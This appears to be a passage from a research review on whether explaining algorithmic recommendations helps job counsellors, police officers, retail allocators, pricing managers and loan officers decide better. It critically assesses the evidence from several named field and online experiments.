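The researchers randomised centres, but their significance tests for confidence treat each registration as if they had randomised it separately. They shuffled thousands of individual clients' cases and measured how often chance alone produced so large a gap. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that shuffled whole centres could not produce a p-value below 0.05. The reported values below 0.01 therefore overstate how strongly the experiment rules out chance differences between centres.

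Wan and colleagues reasonably argue that comparing clients with many matches to clients with few cancels out any general difference in confidence between centres. They add that the gap grew as the difference in matches grew, which a simple difference between centres would not produce. But clients with many matches are often older or on the subsidy. If counsellors in the treated centres happened to be more at ease with such clients, the same pattern would appear, including the gradient. Confidence scores from the same centres before the experiment would help to rule this out. Counsellors in the two arms were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, though their monthly caseloads differed.

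The pandemic began halfway through the study. Counsellors' confidence in the final ratings of high-risk clients was 0.2 points lower in the second quarter of 2020 than in late 2019, and this drop was larger than most of the effects attributed to the explanation. The statistical models adjust for changes over time that affected all centres equally, but not for any differences between towns in how hard lockdown hit employers.

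The pandemic may also have affected whose predictions turned out to be right. Every client's first year of unemployment overlapped with it, and jobs were harder to find, so more high ratings would have come true and more overrides would have looked mistaken. Counsellors' optimism about graduates might have been more accurate in an ordinary year, and Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion about accuracy to the period of the trial.

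Even the accuracy figures don't show whether clients were better off. If a counsellor rates a client as high risk and gives them extra help, and the client then finds a job within the year, the rating counts as wrong. A study of outcomes would compare how many clients in each arm found work, and how soon.

### What would show that the confidence was unwarranted

In 2022, Wan and colleagues called the added confidence unwarranted, but they measured only confidence. To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether accuracy rose too. Suppose that counsellors without explanations are right 70% of the time when their confidence averages 3.7, and 75% of the time when it averages 3.9. If an explanation raises confidence from 3.7 to 3.9 on comparable clients, the increase is warranted if accuracy also rises to 75%, but not if it stays at 70%. Researchers should also check accuracy for the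 clients with no matches, where a fall in confidence would be justified if counsellors were wrong more often.

The team collected confidence scores and unemployment outcomes for the same clients, so it could repeat the 2022 analysis with accuracy instead of confidence. The closest published result covers high ratings that counsellors kept when college education was listed. Their confidence rose by 0.17 and their accuracy, if anything, fell. Future trials could also ask counsellors for a probability instead of a score from 1 to 5, because a score of 4 has no agreed meaning, while counsellors who say 80% should be right in about 80 of 100 such cases.

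Unwarranted confidence could harm job seekers only if it changed how counsellors treat them. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) examined this step for predictions shown without explanations, in an experiment with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. The caseworkers first estimated how long each person would be unemployed, then saw the algorithm's estimate for a randomly chosen half of their cases. Recording the caseworkers' estimates avoids guesswork about their beliefs, and randomising across cases avoids having to compare a handful of offices.

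When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, caseworkers were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month, especially if they too had expected a short spell. Those job seekers found work sooner, with no sign of lower earnings afterwards, but the service had wanted the extra effort to go to people at risk of long unemployment. Agreement with the algorithm was enough to change who got attention, even though its predictions were nearly uninformative. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates.

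Arni and Körtner attribute this to caseworkers' worry about blame, because a supervisor who could see a favourable prediction would be less willing to accept that a long spell of unemployment was due to a difficult case. They do not attribute it to confirmation bias, since caseworkers' stated beliefs moved only a little more with the algorithm than without it.

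## Police officers and predictive policing

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Like job counsellors, the officers who receive these forecasts often have firm views. Results are harder to measure in policing because officers' activity produces much of the data on crime.

### An experiment with Dutch officers

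In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch street-level officers where they would wait to intercept fleeing suspects. Each officer read up to three invented scenarios online: a burglary, a raid on a cash machine and a stabbing. A map showed two possible positions, and a mock system recommended one of them. The mock system was based on software that the Dutch police were developing. The officers made 294 decisions with this advice.

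The researchers randomised both whether the advice came with an explanation and whether it matched what officers would usually think, which they had worked out from interviews with police. In the cash machine scenario, for example, the suspects left in a fast car. Officers know that such suspects tend to use the motorway, so they would usually choose the position near it. Before starting, all the officers read that the system usually judged escape routes better than a person, and that they should take its advice seriously but could reject it.

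Officers chose a position and then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The published article reports the effects on trust. *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms* (Selten, 2021), a master's thesis on the same data, also reports the positions the officers chose.

| Advice | Explanation | Average trust | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched usual judgement | No | 5.26 | 48 of 56 (86%) |
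| Matched usual judgement | Yes | 5.25 | 66 of 76 (87%) |
| Contradicted it | No | 4.73 | 26 of 72 (36%) |
| Contradicted it | Yes | 4.98 | 30 of 90 (33%) |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment, by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40), so the effect could easily be zero. Officers followed 58% of the advice whether or not it came with an explanation.

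Much of the gap between 86% and 36% would exist without any advice. In another 67 decisions, the system rated the two positions equally likely and recommended neither, and officers chose the usual position 73% of the time. Matching advice raised that share to 86%, and contrary advice lowered it to 65%. Selten found that only the increase was statistically significant and concluded that officers probably use advice selectively, a form of confirmation bias. However, the sample is too small to distinguish a 13-point shift from an 8-point one. The evidence that agreement affects trust is stronger than the evidence that officers respond only to advice they agree with.

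The explanations also contained little information. In the burglary scenario, officers read that one position was on the fastest route to Germany and that the other was worth considering because burglars often flee along quiet roads. They read the same two reasons whichever position the system recommended. The explanations didn't show how the system had weighed the reasons or when it was likely to be wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that include this information.

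### What the sample could have missed

Selten and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that officers' prior knowledge matters far more than explanations. The interval for the effect of explanations extends to 0.40 points, slightly above the estimated effect of agreement. The interval's width implies that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.38 points, or roughly a third of the typical spread in officers' ratings. It would probably have missed a much smaller effect.

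The estimated effect of explanations on whether officers followed the advice is also imprecise. A rough calculation that treats the 294 decisions as independent gives a range of about 11 percentage points either side of zero. An explanation that changed one decision in ten would matter to a police force, but an experiment of this size would fail to detect that effect more often than not.

An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. In the cash machine and stabbing scenarios, where officers had a clear preference, they followed contrary advice in 18 of 53 cases without an explanation (34%) and 13 of 57 with one (23%). In the burglary scenario, where officers without a recommendation split evenly between the two positions, they followed the advice in 42% of cases without an explanation and 52% with one. These differences could be due to chance, but they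 are what one would expect if explanations helped officers reject advice when they knew better and persuaded them when they were unsure.

Even a real gain in trust might have little effect on whether officers follow the advice. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of following it. If trust caused this difference, a gain of 0.40 points would raise the share of advice followed from 58% to only about 60%. But the decision could also have affected the rating, because officers chose a position before they rated the advice, and those who had just rejected it may have rated it lower to be consistent.

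The scenarios involved no real suspects and so had no right answer. The study therefore can't show whether officers who went to the usual position against the system's advice were right to do so. Selten and colleagues are somewhat reassured by officers' willingness to overrule the system, because they think it could help correct faulty advice.

### Reported trust and appropriate trust

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) gave participants a task with answers that could be scored. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose which of several crime hotspots to patrol, saw a mock AI assistant's recommendation and then made a final choice. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw an explanation in text, graphics or both, which covered the assistant's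 confidence, the factors behind the forecast and a similar past case.

The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online workers with no police experience. The researchers measured reported trust on a scale from −100 to +100. They measured appropriate trust in several ways. The most direct was whether participants followed correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones.

Officers who saw hybrid explanations reported average trust of 61, compared with 41 for the other officers. The researchers give no statistical test for this difference, and with 12 officers spread over four conditions, one unusually trusting or sceptical person can change an average substantially. One officer in the group without explanations had rated their trust in predictive policing at 2 out of 10 before starting. Among the online workers, explanations had no detectable effect on reported trust,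 although workers rated the graphics and the hybrid as more useful than no explanation.

No format improved appropriate trust in either group. On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the online workers in three. The assistant was right in four rounds, so the online workers would have done better by always accepting its advice.

The study's design may have limited how much explanations could help. The researchers decided in advance which hotspot was correct and varied how much location data the assistant had. The assistant was right in two of the four rounds with good data and two of the four with poor data, so anyone who sensibly trusted it more when it had better data would have gained nothing. The investigation notes were a better guide, because they pointed to the correct hotspot in all four rounds where the participant was supposed to know the area well.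 The result is therefore weak evidence against the usefulness of explanations that reveal a model's real weaknesses.

Participants' comments suggest one way explanations can produce compliance. Twelve online workers said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work. Half of the retired officers said they did their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation.

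### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people whom a model had rated at high risk of gun violence. The score estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of shooting anyone. The model used only two inputs: how many people arrested with that person were later killed, and how many people arrested with any of the person's co-arrestees were later killed. It gave more weight to recent arrests.

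*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this first version. Headquarters told commanders to tailor their response to each person and to use the city's existing gang violence programmes where possible, but gave them little practical direction. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their districts. In more than two-thirds, nobody mentioned the list. In seven of the 22 districts, commanders sent officers to find the people on it, often at home. In ten, they asked officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the other five used both approaches.

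The researchers compared people on the list with similar people who had arrest records but were not on it. Over the next year, people on the list had 39% higher odds of any recorded interaction with the police. They were no less likely to be shot or killed, but their odds of being arrested for a shooting were 2.88 times as high. That last estimate is based on only nine arrests among the 426 people on the list.

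One explanation, offered by Chicago police, is that after a shooting they looked for possible suspects on the list, even though it forecast who might be killed. Another is that the department, which used its own intelligence as well as the scores to decide who went on the list, may have chosen people whom officers already suspected of violence. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records.

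The finding on victims is also uncertain. The odds of being shot were about 20% lower for people on the list, but the margin of error runs from roughly 63% lower to 75% higher. Citywide, homicides fell by about four a month after the list arrived, but the researchers found similar falls when they reran the analysis with false start dates up to six months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list existed. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the following year were on the list, so even a perfect response to every name could have prevented very few deaths.

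Better explanations might have helped commanders distinguish people who were dangerous from people who were in danger because of whom they knew. The model did not separate these groups, which need different responses. According to Saunders and colleagues, later versions listed each person's risk factors to help police choose a response. The evaluation did not cover those versions, so it cannot show whether the extra information improved anything. Commanders who knew why someone had a high score would still have needed something useful to offer that person.

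### Shreveport's maps

In 2012, the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a model that predicted which blocks were at higher risk of property crime. According to the research organisation RAND, which evaluated the trial, three randomly chosen districts received maps highlighting those blocks, while three others continued to target areas where property crimes had recently occurred. Both groups had money for overtime, so the trial compared the forecasts with ordinary crime mapping and did not test the effect of extra policing.

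The forecasts did not reduce property crime compared with the usual maps. Saunders and colleagues, who also ran the Shreveport evaluation, suggest that the approach may not work, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, or some districts may not have carried it out as planned. RAND reports that it was difficult to recruit officers for the operations and to coordinate a single plan of action. As in the job-centre experiment, the researchers randomised too few places for a strong test. With three pairs of districts, the lowest possible p-value from reshuffling them is 0.125.

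Forecasts may work better elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues also describe a trial in which an algorithm identified high-risk places better than crime analysts did, and patrols sent to those places reduced crime. Developers of the software co-authored that study. The trial compared two sources of forecasts, so, like the Shreveport trial, it cannot show whether explaining a forecast makes patrols more effective.

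### Analysts between the model and the patrol

In some forces, patrol officers never see the model's output directly. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva studied a Dutch force in which intelligence officers interpreted an opaque model's predictions for their colleagues. As Beer, Mindlin and colleagues summarise the study in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, the intelligence officers began as intermediaries between data scientists and users, and eventually replaced the model's predictions with their own.

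Explanations are harder to test when an intelligence officer has changed the model's recommendation, because an accurate account of the model no longer explains what the patrol receives. The patrol may still believe it is following the model, and evaluators could attribute to the model a fall in crime that came from the intelligence officer's judgement. The changes might improve the forecasts if intelligence officers know about a recent arrest or a closed road that the model lacks, but they might also discard useful patterns in the data. To find out, a force would have to keep both versions of each forecast and compare them with later crimes.

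Beer and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Each week, a central team sends forecasts of burglary risk to local police analysts, who evaluate them and pass them on to operational units. The researchers gave four analysts a tool that answered set questions about a forecast, such as which attributes mattered most. The analysts liked seeing information that had been unavailable to them, but struggled with the tool's statistical language. One wanted an explanation that a neighbourhood was at low risk because people there could not afford expensive watches, so burglars stayed away.

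A story like that is easy to pass on to a patrol, but it is a causal claim that the model cannot support. An intermediary who supplies one may make the forecast more convincing without making it more accurate.

The tool could also give analysts a clear but unfaithful explanation, describing a calculation that the police's model had never made. The researchers could not use that model, so they trained substitutes to imitate it. In some regions, the substitute found only about a quarter of the areas at risk. In others, it found about half, but most of the areas it flagged were false alarms.

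The effect of explanations on patrols depends on how free officers are to depart from a forecast. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar systems in which Dutch police treated the forecasts as a "helping hand", while German officers had less room to deviate. When officers have to follow the forecast, an explanation can change their opinion of it but has little effect on where they patrol.

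### Why arrests are a poor measure of success

None of these studies randomly gave some officers explanations and then measured crime, stops or harm to residents. The two experiments that randomised explanations used invented cases, and the evaluations in Chicago and Shreveport tested whole programmes. A direct test would give every district the same forecasts, add explanations in randomly chosen districts, and record where patrols went and what happened there.

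Such a trial should not judge success by arrests. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and a force has ten patrols that each detect two offences. A model wrongly forecasts more offending in the first neighbourhood. Without an explanation, the force sends six patrols there and four to the second, so officers make 12 arrests in the first and 8 in the second. With a persuasive explanation, the force sends eight patrols to the first and two to the second, and arrests change to 16 and 4.

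The share of arrests in the predicted neighbourhood has risen from 60% to 80%, so the forecast appears more accurate. But offending has not changed and is still equal in both neighbourhoods. If the force retrains the model on these arrests, the next forecast will probably point to the same neighbourhood even more strongly. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research by Ensign and others on this feedback loop, in which forecasts repeatedly send police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rates.

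Chicago had a similar problem, but with people instead of places. If detectives look first at the names on a list, they may solve more shootings, or they may arrest listed people more readily on the same evidence. Arrests rise either way. Convictions would be somewhat more informative, but they would also miss offenders whom nobody investigated.

Crimes reported by victims depend less on where patrols go, although people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police. Surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims avoid that problem but cost more. Homicide records are fairly complete, but homicides are so rare that a trial would need to be very large. A trial should also count stops in which officers found nothing. If an explanation made officers more confident in a wrong forecast, much of the harm would come from these stops, and neither arrest figures nor crime rates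 would show it.

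## Retail staff overruling a model they understand

Results are easier to measure in shops than in policing, because tills record sales and stock systems record when products run out. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with staff at a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each shop. Staff followed a model less when they could see how it worked, contrary to what earlier research had suggested, and sales suffered.

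### The experiment at Tapestry

The company was Tapestry, the New York group behind Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators divide stock among many shops. A shop that gets too few handbags runs out and loses sales, and a surplus at one shop may leave another short.

Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes the experiment's two models. For half of their decisions, allocators saw recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays, and allocators could not easily work out how it reached a figure. Both models' recommendations conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

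Allocators accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the interpretable one. When the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. DeStefano and colleagues found this pattern in decisions that allocators saw as highly uncertain, so it may not extend to products with predictable sales.

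The result puzzled the researchers, who then carried out 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten of the decision-makers, two managers and two developers.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

DeStefano and colleagues concluded from the interviews that staff had engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", which is when people reject an interpretable model's recommendation because they mistakenly believe they understand the complex processes behind it. When the three-week average produced a surprising figure, allocators looked for the reason, built a story connecting the model's inputs to its output, and overruled the recommendation because of it.

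Suppose a shop sold 10, 12 and 20 bags in the last three weeks, and the model gives those weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends 2 + 3.6 + 10, or about 16 bags. An allocator who had expected to send 10 can see that last week's 20 raised the recommendation. They remember a street festival near the shop, decide that the 20 was a fluke, and send 12. This corrects an error if the festival caused the extra sales, but leaves the shop short if the bag was becoming popular.

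In this invented case, the allocator understands the model perfectly. The rule shows which week raised the recommendation but not why customers bought more bags that week, and the override depends entirely on that reason. An allocator who understands the arithmetic can easily feel that they understand demand too. If a machine-learning model recommended the same 16 bags, the allocator would have no single number to explain away. Something similar may have happened in the job centres, where explanations were most harmful when counsellors overrode a rating after seeing a reason they disputed.

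The interviews suggest this account more than they confirm it. The researchers held them to explain a result they already had, and an allocator with a good reason for an override would also tell a story about it. To test for overconfidence, researchers could ask allocators how well they understand the model, then have them predict its recommendation for a new shop. They could also ask for the reason for each override before the sales figures arrive. The case for overconfidence would be much stronger if allocators who felt sure of their understanding predicted no better than the rest and their overrides lost sales.

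It would also help to know whether allocators mostly raised or cut the recommendations. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* points out that ordering more than a system proposes risks spoilage and storage costs, while ordering less risks empty shelves. The extra stockouts at Tapestry suggest that allocators too often cut recommendations, or raised them for one shop and left another short.

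### What else differed between the models

The two models gave allocators different recommendations, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of understanding the model. A three-week average doesn't account for next week's holiday, so an allocator who raises its figure before a holiday is probably right. Two models can perform equally well on average and still make different kinds of mistakes. If the simple model's mistakes were the kind allocators knew how to spot, they had good reason to overrule it more often.

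That could explain the lower acceptance, but it fits poorly with the lower sales, since well-chosen corrections should have raised them. The sales results are therefore the best evidence that many overrides were mistaken. This conclusion assumes that the two models were about equally good in the situations compared. If the machine-learning model was better, shops could have sold more with it even if overriding the simple model did no harm.

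Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm", because people who are unsure what to do take guidance from others with similar knowledge and experience. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to this involvement combined with allocators' inability to question the model, not to the model's hidden workings alone. A cleaner experiment would use one model throughout, show its rule to half the allocators, and tell half of each group that colleagues had helped to build it.

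Colleagues who test a model may find and fix real faults, which is a good reason to trust it in general. But their endorsement applies equally to every recommendation, so it doesn't help an allocator identify which ones are wrong. It probably leads allocators to follow the model, which helped Tapestry only because the model was good.

### One algorithm with different explanations

*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) used the same algorithm for everyone who received advice, so the model did not vary between them. The study analysed results from 609 online participants who played the manager of a bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day without knowing the demand. For 30 rounds, most participants placed an order, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept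 their own figure or switched. Their bonuses depended on their profits.

One group received only general information about the algorithm. Other groups read why it made its recommendations, how it calculated them step by step, or both. Another group saw the algorithm's running profits next to their own.

| What participants saw with the recommendation | Share followed, all | Steady demand | Variable demand |
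|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why the algorithm recommends what it does | 46.5% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates, step by step | 39.9% | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| The algorithm's profits beside their own | 48.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |

Participants who saw both explanations followed the algorithm less than those with general information only (p = 0.015). Those who saw the step-by-step explanation alone also followed it less, but that drop could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.074). Altintas and colleagues attribute the drops to "computational overconfidence", in which people who see how a calculation works come to believe they can do it better themselves. They had expected explanations to matter more when demand was variable, but report that this overconfidence was stronger when demand was steady. The step-by-step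 group's results fit that account, but the group with both explanations shows the opposite pattern, and neither difference between steady and variable demand is statistically significant. Participants with both explanations also had the most to read, so some may have lost patience.

Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. Always following it would have raised profits by about 3% when demand was steady and 27% when it was variable. Because the recommendations were nearly always good, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations would have helped anyone reject a bad one. It does support the part of the Tapestry result suggesting that explaining how a model works can make people follow it less, even when the algorithm is the same. The field experiment could not isolate that effect.

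Seeing the algorithm's profits raised participants' trust in it. These participants followed it slightly more often than the group given general information, but the difference was not significant. The researchers recruited the profit group in September 2022, four months after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

### Showing Zara's managers their own results

The fashion chain Zara tried to increase acceptance without explaining its model. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a system that recommends price cuts during end-of-season clearance sales. One manager per country sets the prices, usually every week. Before the system, managers divided the remaining stock by current weekly sales to estimate how long the stock would last, and typically cut the price if it would outlast the sale.

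The model sets prices to maximise revenue, even if some stock remains unsold. In an invented example, a manager has 100 coats. At €20 they would all sell and bring in €2,000, while at €35 only 70 would sell but bring in €2,450. A manager who wants an empty stockroom will think the higher price is a mistake.

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's clearance pricing system increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to adopt the recommendations willingly. But in the winter sale of 2010, managers set the recommended price in only 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where franchise partners ran them. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Managers overrode the system more often when the stock would take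 longer to sell, which is what they would do if they were still following the old rule.

Financial incentives had also proved insufficient in a field experiment with Japanese vending machines that HKUST (2022) describes. Workers had an incentive to raise sales but resisted an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock. They suggested this was mainly because following it meant more work. An explanation would not have solved that problem. Workload also mattered at Zara. For each extra price category they had to manage within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the system about 2.6 percentage points more often, while franchise managers overrode it 1.5 points less often.

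Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added the revenue from the sale so far, as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. A manager who had taken €55,000 from stock worth €100,000 at regular prices would see 55. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year. A 55 is hard to interpret on its own, but a manager who also sees last year's 50 can tell that this year's sale is ahead.

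The first change had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers followed the system. After the second, their adherence rate rose by about 9.5 points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe the second change as making the feedback more interpretable. It made revenue, the model's goal, easier for managers to judge, but didn't explain how the model had arrived at a price. Being better able to judge revenue may have been enough to make a recommendation to hold the price look sensible.

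IESE, the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, summarised the research in *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023). The summary advises companies to make the logic behind recommendations clear, especially when it departs from an old rule of thumb. Zara's two changes did not test that advice, and the Tapestry result is a reason to be cautious about it. Telling managers that a price should maximise revenue may help, but showing them the full calculation may give them more to dispute.

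Feedback on results can mislead, because a manager who beats last year's figure may have had better clothes to sell, or colder weather for selling coats. Altintas and colleagues could show what the algorithm would have earned in the same rounds because they controlled demand. Zara could not know what a coat would have earned at the price a manager rejected, so managers could not learn from the feedback whether a particular override had been a mistake.

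### How much the new screen changed

Zara introduced each change in every country at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used managers of Zara's own stores as a comparison group. But those managers saw the same screens and had helped to improve them, and according to UCLA Anderson Review, they also followed the system slightly more often afterwards. If the new screen caused that rise, the estimate of 9.5 points is too low. It could also be too high, because franchise managers started from a lower rate and may have been catching up anyway. The researchers adjusted for the number of sales campaigns in which each manager had used the system, and they call their results on the two changes preliminary.

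After the second change, the rate of following the system rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed it least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Managers with unusually low or high rates in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, whatever their employer does. This can explain much of the contrast between the quarters, though not the average rise across all franchises. The first change, which had no detectable average effect, was also followed by a 16-point fall in the top quarter. The new screen may still have helped reluctant managers most.

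Zara wanted managers to follow the system to increase revenue. Overall, managers followed it more often and the revenue measure rose between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013, but the clothes, the weather and the economy also changed over those three years. IESE also reports that managers who deviated more from the recommendations earned less revenue. Unpopular stock could cause both, because it sells slowly, which tempts managers to override the system, and it brings in less money at any price.

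The pilot is better evidence that the system can raise revenue, but it tested the whole system, not the new screen. If following every recommendation instead of none were worth the full 5.8%, and each recommendation contributed equally, following 9.5 percentage points more of them would add only about 0.55% to clearance revenue. The true figure could be higher if managers stopped making their most expensive overrides, or lower if they also gave up overrides based on local knowledge, such as a holiday the model had missed. Zara operated in 84 countries by the winter of 2013, so it could have shown the new screen in a random half of them and compared revenue between the two halves, though an effect of half a percent would be hard to detect even then.

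## Loan officers: finding model errors and avoiding explanations

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, so it can check its staff's decisions against a clear result. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. When loan officers had both a long file on the borrower and an explanation of the model's recommendation, fewer of their loans defaulted than when the model decided alone. None of the experiments with job counsellors, police officers or shop staff found that people with an explanation outperformed the model.

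### Short files and long files

The researchers varied whether officers saw a short or long file on an applicant, whether they worked with the model, and whether its recommendation came with an explanation. The short file had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The long file added about 60 more, including alcohol and tobacco purchases, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited places such as shopping centres and hospitals.

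W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), a summary from the school where Lu works, gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Borrower file | Loans that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, before the company used AI | Usual | 12.8% |
| Officers alone | Long | 10.6% |
| Model alone | Long | 5.2% |
| Officers with the model's explained recommendation | Long | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the model. Officers with the explained recommendation had a default rate 7.5 percentage points lower than officers working alone. The model by itself achieved 5.4 points of that reduction, and the officers added the other 2.1.

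They did not detectably improve on the model when they had the long file without an explanation, or an explanation with only the short file. This suggests that the explanation mattered, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of explained and unexplained recommendations. One group beat the model by a statistically significant margin and another did not, which can happen even when the two groups differ very little. The school's summary also doesn't give the number of loans for any group, so the rates could be less precise than they look.

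Lu and Zhang explain the result using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. They expected a complicated file to push officers towards slow thinking, and an explanation to give officers reasoning to compare with their own. Their analysis suggests that officers who had both began to rethink cases, noticing unfamiliar items and connecting them with overlooked ones that could correct the model's mistake.

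A simpler reason may be that an officer can read all 12 items in a short file but is unlikely to weigh 70 carefully, so an explanation that picks out a few helps the officer decide where to look. This would fit the theoretical result that an explanation can help only people who would otherwise miss something. Similarly, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that loan officers used striking facts in the file as red flags that showed them where to gather soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as a borrower's reputation or relationships.

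The officers also reduced a gender gap in the model's decisions when they saw the explanations and reconsidered cases. The gap arose because the model relied heavily on online gaming to assess creditworthiness, and men play more than women.

### The people who don't get a loan

A default rate covers only people who received a loan, so officers can lower it by turning more applicants away. Suppose a model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and 26 of them default, a rate of 5.2%. Officers could lower the rate to 3.1% by rejecting 80 of those 500, of whom 13 would have defaulted and 67 would have repaid. The lender would gain only if a default cost it more than about five times what a repaid loan earns, and 67 people would lose a loan they could have afforded. More skilful officers could reach the same rate without lending to fewer people, by replacing some of the borrowers who would default with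 applicants who would repay. Default rates alone are not enough to tell which of the two happened.

To find out who was wrongly rejected, a lender has to lend to people it would normally refuse. *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction* (Lu, Zhang and Li, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which a Chinese microloan company did this. For three weeks in December 2017, it approved a random 40% of applicants without screening. Normally it screened everyone and approved 40–45%. Of the 5,214 unscreened loans, 59% defaulted, and the company lost an average of 729 yuan (about $109) per loan.

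Few lenders would want to repeat that, but the data are valuable because researchers can give officers applications from such a period and know the right answer for every one, including those the officers reject. This would be a mock task rather than a field experiment.

### Better overrides without more of them

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) examined when officers' disagreements with an algorithm improved lending decisions. Their field experiment had four conditions: limited or rich information about the borrower, each with or without the algorithm's rationale. The paper shares two authors, a research grant and much of its design with Lu and Zhang's, and may use the same loans. The two papers are therefore best treated as one body of evidence, and the second doesn't count as a replication.

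In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu reports that showing officers the algorithm's rationale did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective and more effective. Officers working with the algorithm rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. This is evidence that they did not improve their results just by being more cautious.

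A measure of compliance would miss this kind of benefit. In an invented example, a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and officers override it 10 times. Without a rationale, they overturn 2 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones, so 84 decisions are correct. With a rationale, they overturn 7 wrong ones and 3 right ones, so 94 are correct. Compliance is 90% in both cases, but officers do worse than the model without a rationale and better than it with one.

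Wang and colleagues found that loan officers helped when they noticed that the factors the algorithm highlighted were inconsistent with each other. Officers whose decision-making differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more, but these differences did not make the collaboration more valuable, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

### Working through a contradiction

In another invented case, a model recommends refusing a loan to a mother of two teenagers. According to the explanation, her spending on gaming cards raised her predicted risk, while four earlier loans repaid on time and a regular daily commute lowered it. The listed reasons mostly favour lending, so the officer looks more closely at the gaming cards. The long file shows that she has no games on her phone and usually buys the cards just before school holidays, so they are probably for her children.

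The model had learned what buying gaming cards predicts about applicants in general, most of whom presumably buy them for themselves. The officer now has a reason to think this pattern doesn't apply to this applicant, and approves the loan. A second applicant has spent as much on gaming cards, but has also missed two payments and recently borrowed from three other lenders. All the reasons support refusal, so the officer lets it stand.

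Without explanations, the officer would have seen two refusals and had to search about 70 items on each applicant to find the difference. With the short file, the officer might have doubted the first refusal but could not have investigated it.

How an employer presents the reasons therefore matters. In the job centres, a high risk rating appeared with only the inputs that had raised the risk. A screen designed that way would have shown the loan officer the gaming cards but not the repaid loans or the commute, so the officer would not have seen the contradiction.

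But a feature attribution for a correct prediction will often list mixed reasons too, because most borrowers have some good points and some bad ones. The model in the example had already taken the repaid loans into account and still predicted a default. An officer who overrides every recommendation with mixed reasons will overturn many good ones. The officer's story about the children could also be wrong, just as Tapestry's allocators could be wrong about why sales had jumped, but the long file at least gave the officer some facts to test the story against.

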